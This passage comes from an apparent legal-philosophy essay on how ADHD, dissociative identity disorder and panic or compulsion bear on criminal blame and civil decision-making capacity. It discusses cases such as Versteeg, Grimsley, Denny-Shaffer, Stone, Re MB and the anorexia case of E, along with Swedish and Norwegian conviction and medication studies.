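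An Australian Capital Territory court reached the opposite result in *R v Versteeg (No 2)* (2020). Jake Versteeg pleaded guilty to sexual intercourse without consent and an act of indecency. After some consensual activity, the victim told him clearly, several times, that she did not consent to intercourse. He turned her over and pulled down her clothing while she tried to stop him. A clinical psychologist, Dr Clout, reported that his ADHD was serious and that he had poor judgment and difficulty anticipating consequences. She thought he knew that what he was doing was wrong, but that ADHD and the cannabis use associated with it had reduced his ability to hold back.

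Justice Burns accepted the diagnosis and that these impairments might have contributed to some degree. But he wanted to know how they had contributed to the particular acts, and Clout had not explained how poor impulse control was consistent with the victim's repeated refusals or the force Versteeg used. She had relied on Versteeg's account, which greatly understated what he did. She also had not separated the effects of ADHD from those of his beliefs about consent, which she called problematic. Burns held that Versteeg's moral culpability remained high and sentenced him to 31 months' imprisonment, of which he had to serve eight.

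Burns was right to ask for this connection. An impulse may explain why someone starts an act, but it is much worse at explaining why he continues while someone else tells him to stop. If MacAdam had asked for the same detail about each theft, Matheson might have had trouble providing it.

### What the conviction figures show

In *Criminal convictions in males and females diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, Ångström, Andersson and colleagues (2024) used Swedish national registers to follow 1.2 million people born between 1986 and 1997. They tracked each person from age 15 until 2013 at the latest, and estimated the percentage convicted by then.

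| | With ADHD | Without ADHD |
|---|---|---|
| Men, violent crime | 28.3 | 5.5 |
| Men, non-violent crime | 54.2 | 19.0 |
| Women, violent crime | 11.5 | 1.2 |
| Women, non-violent crime | 30.6 | 7.7 |

These differences are large, though most men with ADHD had no violent conviction. The figures also depend on who gets a diagnosis. *Prevalence of criminal convictions in Norwegian adult ADHD outpatients* (Anker, Ginsberg and Heir, 2021) found that about a quarter of the men and an eighth of the women at a private clinic in Oslo reported a conviction of any kind.

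Poor self-control is only one possible reason for the gap. Families pass on genes and circumstances that may lead to both ADHD and crime, so Ångström and colleagues also compared full siblings. People with ADHD had violent convictions at about 7.4 times the rate of people without it across the whole sample, but at 2.6 times the rate of their siblings without it. This suggests that family background accounts for much of the gap but not all of it. *Functional Impairments and Adverse Outcomes Associated with ADHD* (2026), a literature review, cites a Swedish finding that siblings of people with ADHD had about 50 per cent higher odds of violent crime than unrelated people, even when they did not have ADHD themselves.

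Among men with ADHD, 52.5 per cent of those who also had a substance use disorder were convicted of a violent crime, compared with 20.5 per cent of the rest. Perhaps ADHD leads some people to misuse drugs, which then leads them to crime. The data cannot show whether the substance use disorder came before the crime, because Ångström and colleagues counted the disorder whenever doctors recorded it, even after a conviction.

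### Crime on and off medication

If poor control causes some of these crimes, drugs that improve attention and inhibition should prevent some of them. Lichtenstein, Halldner and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Medication for attention deficit-hyperactivity disorder and criminality*, using Swedish records on 25,656 patients from 2006 to 2009. They compared each patient's rate of criminal convictions while taking medication with the same patient's rate while not taking it. According to Freckelton, the rate was 32 per cent lower for men and 41 per cent lower for women during medicated periods.

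Because this design compares each patient with himself, his genes and childhood cannot explain the difference, but changes in his life might. Losing his job or starting to drink, for example, may lead a man both to stop collecting his prescriptions and to commit a crime. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ADHD drug treatment and risk of suicidal behaviours, substance misuse, accidental injuries*, point out this weakness and add that such studies rely on patients who have both taken the drugs and committed crimes.

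Zhang and colleagues therefore compared newly diagnosed patients who started medication within three months with those who did not, adjusting for factors including their medical and criminal histories. Patients who started and stayed on medication had a 13 per cent lower rate of first convictions over two years, and a 25 per cent lower rate when repeat convictions were included. The benefit was smaller than in the earlier study, and patients who take their medicine reliably may still differ from others in ways not recorded in any register.

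A Norwegian study dealt with that problem by using differences between clinics, some of which prescribe medication much more readily than others. *Effect of Pharmacological Treatment of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder on Criminality* (Widding-Havnerås, Zachrisson and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,624 patients aged 10 to 18 and estimated the effect on those who got medication only because their clinic favoured it. Over four years, one fewer patient faced a violence-related charge for every 14 such patients treated, and one fewer faced a public-order charge for every eight treated. The study found no evidence of an effect on charges for drug, traffic, sexual or property offences.

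This pattern fits the idea that ADHD contributes mainly to crimes people commit in the heat of the moment. It also makes the leniency in *Matheson* look more doubtful, since theft is a property crime. However, a study of teenagers is weak evidence about an adult lawyer. Randomised trials would be better evidence, but *A Remedy for Crime?* (2024), a review of research in prisons, found only one study, with 25 participants, that reported reoffending.

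Even a perfect clinical trial could show only that poor control helps to cause some crimes. Like the voucher trial with cocaine users, it could not show whether a particular offender could have stopped themselves.

### John's house

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly imagines John, a man with ADHD, who sees an attractive house from his car and buys it within minutes, without consulting his wife. They were not looking for a house, and the purchase causes the family financial distress. If most people did this, we would take it as a sign that they did not care what their wives thought. Arpaly thinks we should not blame John, because his disorder leaves him unable to stop and think, so the purchase does not show that kind of indifference. She assumes that he has not knowingly refused his medication.

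Polaris Koi, another philosopher, objects to the idea that John has no self-control. John may well mow the lawn on a hot day and keep quiet when his boss gives him a client he despises. If we excuse the purchase by treating poor self-control as a permanent trait of his, we imply that he is less than fully responsible for these things too. Koi would rather compare John's plea to that of a man who was tied to a chair, which concerns what the man could do in that situation. In effect, Koi wants to excuse John for the purchase without exempting him from responsibility in general.

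The argument depends on people having many ways to control themselves. In the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, a child left alone with a marshmallow could have a second if she waited without eating the first. The children who succeeded often did so by singing, turning their backs or imagining that the marshmallow was a cloud, and Mischel and his colleagues found that they could teach children these tricks. ADHD makes it harder to suppress an impulse by effort alone or to keep one's reasons in mind. But a person with ADHD may still be able to avoid a tempting place, block a website or ask someone to check on their progress.

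Koi asks whether the person had access to a method that would have worked for him. He had access only if he knew about the method and could use it in the circumstances. A prisoner cannot walk away from a cellmate who is taunting him. A girl who hits her brother has not learned how to control herself if her father tells her only that she must. John could have arranged for his bank to require his wife's signature as well as his own on any large payment. He has a good excuse if he had never bought anything like this before and nobody had suggested such an arrangement, but a much weaker one if this is the third house he has bought.

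Other writers base the excuse on biology. The psychologist Robert Eme has argued that ADHD should reduce criminal sentences because it involves a brain dysfunction that is mainly genetic. In *Understanding the Nature of ADHD*, Kewley, Lane and Chong (2024) also stress that differences in self-control are heavily biological, but mainly to argue for better treatment. Twin studies attribute roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in ADHD to genetic differences. That figure describes differences across a population, so it does not show what John could have done when he saw the house. Koi adds that we cannot decide whom to excuse from a biological cause alone, which was also true of the schoolteacher's brain tumour.

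In one experiment, people who read that a child's ADHD had biological causes blamed the child less but also thought the condition less treatable. Biological explanations of Tourette syndrome likewise reduced blame, but people still kept their distance from those with the condition.

Koi's account has its own difficulty, because arranging one's surroundings takes foresight, and people with ADHD often have trouble planning. Freckelton adds that many of them do not recognise their own symptoms. Koi can excuse a man who has never heard of a useful method, but it is less clear what to think of one who knows the method, means to use it and keeps forgetting to set it up. Perhaps he has access to it only if someone helps him.

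Still, courts can investigate the question about access, and some have come close to asking it. In *Paparone v The Queen* (2000), a man in Western Australia who made and sold amphetamines said he had first taken them to relieve his ADHD symptoms. The majority of the appeal court refused to reduce his sentence, partly because nothing suggested that ADHD had kept him from seeking treatment and a prescription. Koi's account does not help Versteeg either. His victim kept telling him to stop, so he did not need foresight or a good memory to be reminded of the reason to stop.

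### A child forgotten in a car

People without a disorder also have lapses of attention, some of them fatal. In July 2008 Miles Harrison drove to his office in Virginia believing that he had dropped off his 21-month-old son, Chase, at day care. The boy was still in the back seat and died in the heat. The journalist Gene Weingarten, who wrote about Harrison and other parents in "Fatal Distraction" (2009), reported that American authorities brought charges in about 60 per cent of such cases and treated the rest as accidents, though the facts were often nearly identical.

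The memory researcher David Diamond has suggested how a loving parent can forget a child in a car. A driver can follow a familiar route largely out of habit, but has to remember a change of plan, such as a stop at day care, at the right moment. If the child is asleep and out of sight, nothing may remind the driver.

Parents like Harrison do not intend any harm, so a prosecutor usually has to rely on negligence. A person is negligent if he fails to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, even if he did not think of the danger. Doing one's best is not always enough to meet this standard. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English defendant built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages, ignored warnings that it might catch fire, and was sued after it did. His lawyer argued that he had honestly used his own judgment, however poor it was. The court rejected this argument because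 it would make the duty of care vary with each person's abilities.

American courts deciding claims for compensation generally make allowances for an adult's physical disability but not for a mental one. A driver with ADHD who misses a red light must therefore pay for the damage like anyone else. The jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes defended this approach in 1881, arguing that a man who is born hasty and awkward causes his neighbours as much trouble as a careless one. His argument supports making such a man compensate the people he harms, but it gives only weak support for punishing him.

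Criminal courts usually require a much worse failure of care. Harrison stood trial for involuntary manslaughter, and the judge acquitted him because his negligence did not show the callous disregard for life that the charge required. In 1961, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a further safeguard. Before punishing someone for negligence, a court should ask whether he failed to take precautions that a reasonable person would have taken, and whether he could have taken them given his own mental and physical capacities. The second question would let a court take ADHD into account. It would help Harrison, whose memory was ordinary, only if we knew why it failed that morning.

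### Blame for forgetting

Philosophers disagree about what could make forgetting blameworthy. One view is that forgetting is blameworthy when it reveals a lack of concern. Angela Smith gives the example of forgetting a close friend's birthday, which may show that the friend matters less to us than she should. But on this view, most parents who forget a child in a car would not be blameworthy, since few things matter more to them than the child. John would not be blameworthy either if he loves his wife and was simply carried away.

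Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas appeal instead to *vigilance*, the ability to keep a goal ready so that it comes to mind when needed. On their view, someone who had this ability and failed to exercise it can be to blame for forgetting, however much he cared. This explains why a devoted parent might still feel guilty and not merely unlucky. Their view is less helpful in deciding when the ability was available, because everyone's attention wanders and nobody can check every minute that he has remembered everything. A parent can still take precautions, such as leaving his bag beside the child seat every day or asking the day care centre to ring if the child does not arrive. But if he has never imagined that he could forget his child, he may see no reason to do either.

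In experiments published in 2019, Murray and four colleagues asked people to judge characters who had forgotten to do something. Participants' judgments of responsibility depended on how much stress the character was under, but not on how much he cared about the task. Most people therefore seem to think that caring is not enough to excuse a lapse. This counts against the claim that ordinary blame for forgetting is always blame for indifference, though it doesn't show that most people are right.

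### Whether the diagnosis should matter

Suppose two fathers each forget a child for an hour on a mild day, and neither child is hurt. One father has ADHD, and the other has slept three hours a night for a week. If remembering was equally hard for both, the diagnosis alone is no reason to blame the father with ADHD less.

A diagnosis can still be useful evidence. If the first father has been forgetful since he was seven, and has lost jobs and friends because of it, we have less reason to think that he forgot because he did not care. His history also suggests that remembering takes more effort for him than for most people. But it gives him a warning that the tired father may not have had, so he has more reason to set an alarm or ask for help. By Koi's standard, a diagnosis might even weaken his excuse if it came with good advice that he ignored.

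The psychiatrist's remark about the Canadian schoolboy also suggests that the line between having ADHD and not having it is partly a matter of convention. In *Disability and Moral Responsibility*, Vehmas (2011) describes three pupils in Wisconsin who vandalised two elementary schools together, causing $40,000 of damage. One avoided expulsion after his mother obtained a statement from a private psychologist that he had ADHD. The other two avoided it only by withdrawing from the school. Vehmas does not show that the first boy found it harder to stop than his friends did. To justify treating him differently, the school would have needed to know how ADHD affected what he did that day, and whether the other boys had similar difficulties that no psychologist had assessed.

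## Dissociative identity disorder and State v. Grimsley

People with ADHD may act before they think, but nobody doubts that they are the ones acting. Some defendants with dissociative identity disorder (DID), however, say that another personality had taken over, and that the person now on trial knew nothing about it and could not have prevented it.

*Dissociation* is a disruption in the normal joining of memory, awareness, identity and control of action. Mild forms are common, as when a driver gets home and cannot recall the last few miles. Psychiatrists called DID multiple personality disorder until 1994. A person with DID has two or more distinct identities that repeatedly take control of her behaviour, and gaps in memory too large to be ordinary forgetting. Clinicians call the identity that is in charge most of the time the *host* and the others *alters*.

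Most patients with dissociative identity disorder report severe abuse in childhood, and many specialists think the disorder begins when a child cannot connect unbearable experiences with the rest of her life. Sceptics think patients have picked up many of the symptoms from therapists, books and films, and some doubt that the disorder exists.

### Robin and Jennifer

In 1980 Ohio prosecutors charged a woman named Grimsley with drunk driving. Her blood alcohol was 0.21 per cent, about twice the level at which state law presumed a driver was under the influence. She had been in therapy for multiple personality disorder since 1977. Her defence was that she was usually Robin, but news of a lump in her breast had turned her into Jennifer, who was impulsive, angry and frightened and had a drinking problem. Robin did not know what Jennifer was doing, could not control her and remembered very little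 of it. The prosecution seems to have accepted the psychiatric evidence.

In *State v. Grimsley*, Judge Black (1982), writing for a panel of three appeal judges, held that drunk driving was a strict liability offence, so the prosecution did not have to prove any mental element. Grimsley could still argue that her conduct was not voluntary. Ohio law treated convulsions and movements during sleep or unconsciousness as involuntary, and she claimed that Jennifer's driving was equally beyond Robin's control.

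Black was willing to assume that the break between Robin and Jennifer was complete, but he replied that there was "only one person driving the car". It did not matter which state of consciousness she was in, as long as she was conscious and acting of her own will. Nobody had shown that Jennifer was unconscious or that her movements were involuntary.

Grimsley also pleaded insanity. Ohio then had a control test as well as a cognitive one, so she could argue that Robin neither knew that Jennifer was doing wrong nor could stop her. Black found no proof that Grimsley, "as Robin or as Jennifer or as both", had lacked knowledge of the wrongdoing or the ability to refrain. He did not explain this finding, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier assumption that Jennifer alone was in control, since Robin then could not have refrained. The ruling makes sense only if Robin's inability is irrelevant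 whenever Jennifer was able to refrain, which Grimsley disputed.

The court reversed Grimsley's conviction anyway, because the trial judge had wrongly refused her a jury, so Black's rulings served as guidance for a retrial. Other courts have adopted them. In *Kirkland v. State* (1983), a Georgia court upheld the conviction of a woman who had robbed a bank in a dissociative state, and refused to divide responsibility among "the various inhabitants of the mind". In 2012 an Ohio appeals court upheld the assault and drunk driving convictions of a woman named Dumas, who had at least seven personalities. Midpage's *State v. Dumas*, a summary of that decision, lists *Grimsley* among the main cases the court cited.

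### Milligan and Denny-Shaffer

Four years before *Grimsley*, another Ohio court acquitted Billy Milligan, who had the same diagnosis and was accused of several robberies and rapes at Ohio State University. Crime Library's *Multiple Personalities* reports that ten of his 23 personalities had appeared by the time of his trial, including one with a British accent who could write Arabic. *Dissociative identity disorder*, a review for psychiatrists, says the court found him not guilty by reason of insanity because he lacked an integrated personality. The prosecution and the defence had agreed on that verdict, so nobody argued against that reasoning in court. The acquittal caused public outrage, and most later defendants who tried the same defence lost.

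The most important exception is the case of Bridget Denny-Shaffer, a nurse in New Mexico. In May 1991 she walked into a hospital nursery in a lab jacket, said she was a medical student, and left with a newborn boy hidden under her arm. She drove to the house of a former boyfriend in Texas and told him she had just given birth to his child. There was blood on the sheets, and she had brought a human placenta, which she asked him to bury in the front yard. The police found the baby almost two weeks later.

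Experts for both sides diagnosed Denny-Shaffer with multiple personality disorder. They agreed that an adolescent alter called Rina had taken the baby, perhaps with another called Bridget, and that the host, Gidget, had not consciously taken part. But neither expert could say that Rina or Bridget was insane. The government's expert, Dr Conroy, thought each of them knew what she was doing or easily could have known. The trial judge held that only the personality in control mattered and refused to consider an insanity defence. He convicted her and sentenced her to 63 months in prison.

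In *United States v. Denny-Shaffer* (1993), the federal appeals court ordered a new trial. Judge Holloway held that the jury should decide whether the host personality, Gidget, had been able to appreciate that the acts were wrong. Congress had by then removed the control test from federal law, so showing only that Gidget could not stop Rina would not have helped Denny-Shaffer. But Gidget had not known about the kidnapping, and Holloway treated this as a failure of understanding, which the federal test still covered. He criticised *Grimsley* and the Georgia cases for offering no convincing analysis.

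Holloway had trouble keeping to one view of who the defendant was. He told the lower court not to let a jury convict Gidget of helping Rina, because nobody can aid and abet herself. He also saw no reason to recognise alters as separate legal persons. But if Gidget and Rina are one person, it is not obvious why Gidget's ignorance should outweigh what Rina knew.

Gidget may also have known more than she seemed to. Conroy's report indicated that Gidget had willingly given Bridget control for much of the spring and knew that Bridget was lying about being pregnant. Judge Logan, who agreed with the result, listed other signs of planning, such as scouting hospitals, checking the boyfriend's blood type and buying baby clothes. He thought a jury could see the defendant, on this evidence, as a disturbed but highly educated nurse who was desperate to keep a man. A host who lets an alter take over, knowing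 roughly what it plans to do, can be blamed for prior fault.

### Three tests on the same facts

American courts have judged defendants with dissociative identity disorder in different ways. A court following *Grimsley* considers the personality that was in control, while one following *Denny-Shaffer* considers the host. In *State v. Rodrigues* (1984), Hawaii's highest court held that each personality must be examined under the Model Penal Code test. It left the final decision to a jury but did not explain what the jury should do if some personalities were sane and others were not.

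On the facts Black assumed, Jennifer chose to drive and could have chosen not to, while Robin was unaware and could do nothing about it. The table shows the result under each test. The last column reverses the roles, so that Robin drives drunk and Jennifer is unaware.

| Whose mind the court considers | Jennifer drives | Robin drives |
|---|---|---|
| The personality in control (*Grimsley*) | guilty | guilty |
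| The host (*Denny-Shaffer*) | not guilty by reason of insanity | guilty |
| Every personality (*Rodrigues*), if one innocent personality is enough to acquit | not guilty by reason of insanity | not guilty by reason of insanity |
| Every personality (*Rodrigues*), if one guilty personality is enough to convict | guilty | guilty |

It seems odd that, under the host test, a verdict on one drive should depend on who was in control during the previous three months. The test seems fair if we think of Robin as the real Grimsley and Jennifer as something that happens to her. Logan thought so, calling the host psychiatry's best definition of who the individual is. But a textbook that Holloway cited defines the host merely as the personality that controls the body for the greatest share of a given period. If Jennifer had been in control for 60 per cent of that summer, she would have been the host,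 and Robin's ignorance would no longer have been a defence.

Conroy also warned that if all the alters, or at least the host, had to be aware of an act, hardly anyone with the disorder could be held responsible for anything. This slightly overstates the problem, since the host would still be responsible for what she does herself. But requiring the host's awareness would excuse her from everything an alter does without her knowledge, however sane and deliberate the alter was.

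### One person or several

The law professor Elyn Saks would excuse more people than Holloway did. In *Jekyll on Trial* (1997), she argued that a person with the disorder is not responsible for a crime unless all of her alters acquiesced in it. An alter acquiesces if it took part in the crime or failed to prevent it when it could have. Robin neither took part nor could have prevented the crime, so Grimsley would be acquitted.

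Saks thought an alter might be a separate person, since some alters reason, use language, are aware of themselves and have their own memories and characters. If Robin is a person, then jailing Jennifer also jails an innocent woman, which the law treats as worse than letting ten guilty people go free. Saks reached the same conclusion if alters are only *like* persons. She also made a version of the argument in which alters are fragments of one deeply divided person. Such a person may decide to do something while important parts of her take no part in the decision. Saks compared this to sleepwalking, which can excuse a crime.

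Stephen Behnke, who taught psychiatry at Harvard, had worked with Saks on the book but later joined the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in arguing against her. Saks had relied on a list of features that the philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks all persons have, such as rationality and self-consciousness. As Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke explain in *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder* (2001), we can use that list to tell a person from a plant, but not to tell whether we have one person or two. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were each a rational, self-conscious user of language, but they were the same man.

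To count persons, they took sharing one brain, together with memories that lead back to the same experiences, as enough to make someone the same person. Robin and Jennifer share a brain. Each remembers hearing about the lump, and each can probably recall something from childhood, before the disorder began, when there was plainly only one girl. Philosophers' invented cases of minds swapping bodies or surgeons swapping brains make it doubtful whether a brain alone or memories alone would be enough, but in real patients the two go together.

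Great differences in character do not make someone two people either. A heroin addict who undergoes a religious conversion can still inherit from his grandfather and be held responsible for his earlier crimes. A man with bipolar disorder may care only about his art one month and only about suicide the next, but he is still the same person.

Saks could reply that Robin had no control over Jennifer. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke answer that nobody can now control what they did yesterday, so if lack of control over a past self were an excuse, every criminal would go free. This answer works best when the host is absent during the crime and returns later, as Robin was said to have done. It is less convincing when two identities are conscious together and one watches helplessly while the other acts, though Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke see no reason why that should matter. They think that saying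 one identity must not suffer for what another did already assumes that the identities are different people.

Saks thinks every part of the person must have had some control over the act, Holloway thinks the usual self must have had it, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke think it is enough if the person had it in whatever state she was in at the time. I agree with Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke that Grimsley was one person. That alone does not make her guilty, because a sleepwalker is one person too. A court should ask what she understood and could control while she was driving, as it would with anyone else. Some patients have an identity that believes it is a small child. If such a patient took a stranger's car while believing she was six, a court might well find that she did not understand what she was doing, and it could excuse her without deciding how many people she was.

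No one claimed anything like that about Jennifer, but part of Saks's argument still applies. Robin had spent three years in therapy and presumably had good reasons not to drink and drive. If Jennifer could not recall those reasons, it was harder for her to refrain than for an ordinary drinker who ignores his better judgment. That could be a reason for a lighter sentence, though Grimsley's therapy also counts against her. If she had learned in therapy that Jennifer drank, she could, as Robin, have given her car keys to a friend when bad news arrived.

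### Whether memories pass between identities

Both Saks's argument and the host test depend on what each identity can know about the others. The Dutch psychologist Rafaële Huntjens and her colleagues have tested whether memories are available only to the identity that formed them. In an experiment published in 2003, 31 patients learned a list of words in one identity, then switched to another identity and learned a second list. Afterwards, 21 of them said that in the second identity they had no memory of learning the first list.

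If that were true, the patients should have been unable to recognise words from the first list, and that list should not have interfered with their memory of the second. But on both measures they scored about the same as volunteers without the disorder.

Lists of ordinary words may be a poor test of amnesia between identities, since the memories patients are thought to block are personal or painful. In 2012 Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally instead used facts from patients' own lives, such as the name of a best friend. Eleven patients took part while in an identity that claimed not to know another identity's facts. They sorted words on a screen as quickly as possible, and they slowed down when one of those facts appeared. People tend to hesitate when they recognise something, so the identity that denied knowing the facts seems to have had access to them.

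Other results are more mixed. Eich and colleagues tested nine patients in 1997 and found that seeing a picture in one identity helped them recognise a fragment of it in another, but seeing a word in one identity did not help them complete it from its first letters in another. All these samples are small, and most of the patients were in treatment, which may have begun to join their memories.

The experiments count against the idea that alters are separate people who cannot access each other's memories, and they give a jury some reason to doubt a host who says she could not have known anything about what an alter did. They do not show that the patients were lying. Someone can sincerely believe that she has no memory of something and still react to it, and such a belief may be a large part of the disorder. The experiments also cannot show whether Robin was aware of the drive while it was happening,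 because being able to retrieve a memory later is not the same as being aware at the time.

### Feigning and the exclusion of evidence

Courts also worry that defendants will invent an alter to take the blame. Kenneth Bianchi, one of the two "Hillside Stranglers" who murdered young women in Los Angeles in the 1970s, produced an alter called Steve under hypnosis, and Steve confessed. After the psychiatrist Martin Orne told Bianchi that real cases usually have more than two personalities, a third, Billy, soon appeared. The police discovered that Steve's full name belonged to a psychology graduate whose credentials Bianchi had stolen. Bianchi gave up the defence and pleaded guilty.

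A trick like Orne's may expose an outright fraud, but it cannot show how badly a genuine patient was affected on a particular day. Some people who have the disorder also exaggerate it. Structured interviews and questionnaires help clinicians diagnose the disorder, but they depend heavily on what the patient reports, and hypnosis can create false memories.

Some courts have responded by keeping the evidence from the jury. In *State v. Lockhart* (2000), a man charged with sexual assault wanted to present evidence of DID, and West Virginia's highest court upheld its exclusion because the diagnosis was too speculative. Bianchi's history may help explain that caution, but the case of William Greene, a Washington man accused of attacking his therapist, was different. Judge Ellington (1998), writing for the state's Court of Appeals, recorded that state mental health professionals had diagnosed Greene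 and treated him for almost three years before the alleged attack, so he could hardly have invented the disorder for his trial.

Washington's Supreme Court nevertheless held in 1999 that the trial judge had rightly excluded the evidence. It accepted that psychiatrists generally recognise the disorder, but found no reliable way to judge legal sanity from the symptoms, partly because courts had not agreed on whether to consider the host, the alter in control or every personality. This is a strange reason to blame the experts, since a psychiatrist can describe what Greene seemed to understand in each state, but only a court or a legislature can decide which state matters. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that excluding all the evidence had violated Greene's constitutional right to present a defence.

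### A "whoosh" and a sleepwalker

Dissociation can also be brief and involve no second identity. Bert Stone, a Canadian, testified that his wife was insulting him in his truck when he felt a "whoosh" sweep over him. When his eyes focused again, he was holding a hunting knife and she was dead. He had stabbed her 47 times. He hid her body in a toolbox, flew to Mexico, and gave himself up some weeks later.

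Stone's lawyers pleaded automatism, but the trial judge let the jury consider only the kind caused by a mental disorder, which would not have led to a full acquittal. The jury rejected that defence and convicted him of manslaughter. In *R v Stone* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Bastarache, for the majority, held that a defendant who pleads automatism must prove that he probably acted involuntarily. If he blames a psychological shock, the judge should ask whether a normal person might have dissociated in the same situation. Bastarache held that a wife's insults did not meet that test. The dissenting judges would have let the jury decide whether Stone deserved a full acquittal.

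In 1987, Kenneth Parks, a Canadian sleepwalker, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured her husband. He then drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed people. He had severe cuts to his hands but did not seem to feel them. Five medical experts testified that he had been asleep throughout, and the prosecution offered no expert to contradict them. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld his acquittal in 1992 and agreed that his sleepwalking was not a disease of the mind.

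Parks and Stone gave similar accounts of their experiences, but the evidence in their cases was very different. Parks had a personal and family history of sleep disorders, got on well with his wife's parents and went straight to the police. Stone was quarrelling with the woman he killed, and he hid her body afterwards. Bastarache also wrote that the legal question is whether an act was voluntary, not whether the person was conscious. Consciousness and voluntary control usually occur together, but a person having certain kinds of seizure may be fully aware that his arm is jerking and unable to stop it.

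### Control, awareness and memory

Defendants who plead dissociation often conflate three claims: that they could not control an act, that they were not aware of it, and that they do not remember it. The psychiatrist John Beahrs separates the first two. He writes that before we punish someone, that person must have known what he was doing and why, and must have been able to choose otherwise. He does not list memory as a condition. John Davidson knew that he had shouted at the BAFTA ceremony and remembered it, but had little control over it. A man who drinks until he blacks out may argue with a barman and drive home, knowing at the time what he is doing, and recall none of it the next day.

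Grimsley could barely answer questions in court about her drive, and she argued that this showed Robin had not been conscious of it. Black replied that the same argument would free every defendant whose memory is blocked. If Robin and Jennifer were separate people, Robin lacked control and awareness as well as memory. If they were one person, she knew she was driving and could have stopped, and she later forgot most of it. Her defence would then be mostly a claim of amnesia, which does not excuse her because blame depends on her state of mind when she acted.

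Losing the memory may still make a trial unfair, since a defendant who remembers nothing cannot tell her lawyer what happened or contradict a witness. English judges considered this in the case of Guenther Podola, who was hanged in November 1959 for shooting a London policeman earlier that year. Podola said he had lost all memory of the shooting, but a jury decided he was pretending. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that even real amnesia would not have prevented his trial, because he could understand the proceedings and follow the evidence.

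## Civil capacity when fear or compulsion overrides understanding

The judges in Podola's case thought he could be tried because he could follow the evidence, even if he had forgotten the shooting. Civil courts also have to decide whether someone is mentally able to make a particular decision, such as refusing an operation or choosing a pension. Lawyers call this ability *decision-making capacity*. Someone may understand the relevant facts and still be unable to act on them because of panic, illness or compulsion. If a court finds that a person lacks capacity, others may decide for them, or the court may undo a decision they have already made.

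### The needle in Re MB

In February 1997 an English woman of about 23, whom the courts called Miss MB, was 40 weeks pregnant with a baby lying feet first. Her doctors put the risk to the baby from a vaginal birth at 50 per cent, though she was in little physical danger herself. She agreed to a caesarean, but she was terrified of needles and had refused blood tests since her first antenatal visit in December.

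The Court of Appeal's *Re MB* (1997) describes the next few days. She signed two consent forms for the operation but would not let anyone put a needle in her. An anaesthetist offered to use a mask instead, and warned her that she might inhale the contents of her stomach. She accepted the mask, then refused on 18 February after hearing the risks again. Later that day she went into labour. That evening she agreed again, went to the operating theatre and got onto the table, but pushed the mask away when she saw it.

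At 9.55 that night a High Court judge authorised the doctors to operate, with reasonable force if necessary. Miss MB told her barrister to appeal. Three judges heard the appeal at 11 pm and dismissed it at about 1 am. When she learned of this, she signed another consent form and cooperated fully. The doctors delivered a healthy boy without using force.

Lady Justice Butler-Sloss held, for the court, that a woman with capacity may refuse treatment for a bad reason or none, even if she or her baby will die, and that the court had no power to weigh the unborn child's interests against hers. The appeal therefore depended on whether Miss MB had capacity. Under the court's test, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of mental functioning leaves her unable to understand and retain the relevant information, or to "use the information and weigh it in the balance".

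Miss MB plainly understood why she needed the operation. But a psychiatrist who saw her that evening said that when she panicked, she could think of nothing but the needle or mask. The judges found her "temporarily incompetent" on that evidence. They accepted that fear of an operation can be a sensible reason for refusing it. Fear removes capacity only if it is strong enough to "paralyse the will".

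Morse similarly explains craving as a state in which an addict may be able to think only about the drug. In both accounts, a failure of control is also a failure of thought. The judge in an earlier case about needle phobia, *Re L* (1996), combined the two more openly, calling the phobia an involuntary compulsion that left the patient unable to weigh information.

What happened in the operating theatre is good evidence of panic, but Miss MB's refusal earlier that day is harder to classify. She had just heard about a real danger of the mask, and a calm person might have refused for the same reason. She also told her barrister to appeal after she had left the theatre, though the psychiatrist expected such panic to affect her thinking for some time. The strongest defence of the ruling is that she had repeatedly asked for the caesarean herself. The psychiatrist also thought she would probably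 suffer lasting harm if the baby died or was disabled, and little harm from the needle.

When a patient has no history like hers, judges may infer incapacity from the choice itself. In a 1996 Rochdale case, a woman in labour said she would rather die than have a second caesarean. Her obstetrician thought her fully competent. The judge, who had very little time or information, decided that nobody who spoke like that could be weighing things properly. The Court of Appeal doubted that he had the evidence to overrule the obstetrician.

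### What "use or weigh" means

Parliament later adopted much the same test for England and Wales. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person cannot make a decision if he is unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it, or communicate his decision. Under section 2, this inability must result from an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, his mind or brain. The Act presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision is not enough to prove otherwise.

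The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) describe this as a "functional" test, concerned with how a person reaches a decision. The person must be able to use and weigh the information, but need not give it the weight that a doctor would. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may consider the risk of death and decide that his religious duty matters more. Miss MB, in the operating theatre, seems to have been unable to consider the risk to her baby at all.

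### E's refusal to eat

This distinction was harder to apply in a case about anorexia. E, a 32-year-old former medical student, had severe anorexia, a personality disorder and a dependence on alcohol and prescribed opiates. By May 2012 she had eaten no solid food for over a year, and her body mass index was 11.3, well below the healthy minimum of 18.5. Her doctors and parents had agreed to let her die in comfort. Five weeks into that plan, her local authority asked the Court of Protection, which decides such cases, to look into it.

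In *A Local Authority v E & Others* (2012), as summarised by the London barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, Mr Justice Peter Jackson accepted that E understood the information and could retain it and communicate her decision. But he found that she could not meaningfully weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating, because the compulsion to avoid calories had become "the card that trumps all others". He also relied on her extreme weakness and the sedating effect of her drugs.

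In October 2011, with legal advice, E had signed a document refusing tube feeding if she was close to death. It met the Mental Capacity Act's formal requirements, and most doctors at the time thought she had capacity to sign it. But nobody had formally assessed her capacity, and doctors detained her under the Mental Health Act the same day. The judge held that in those circumstances only a full assessment made at the time could have shown that she had capacity, so the refusal was not binding.

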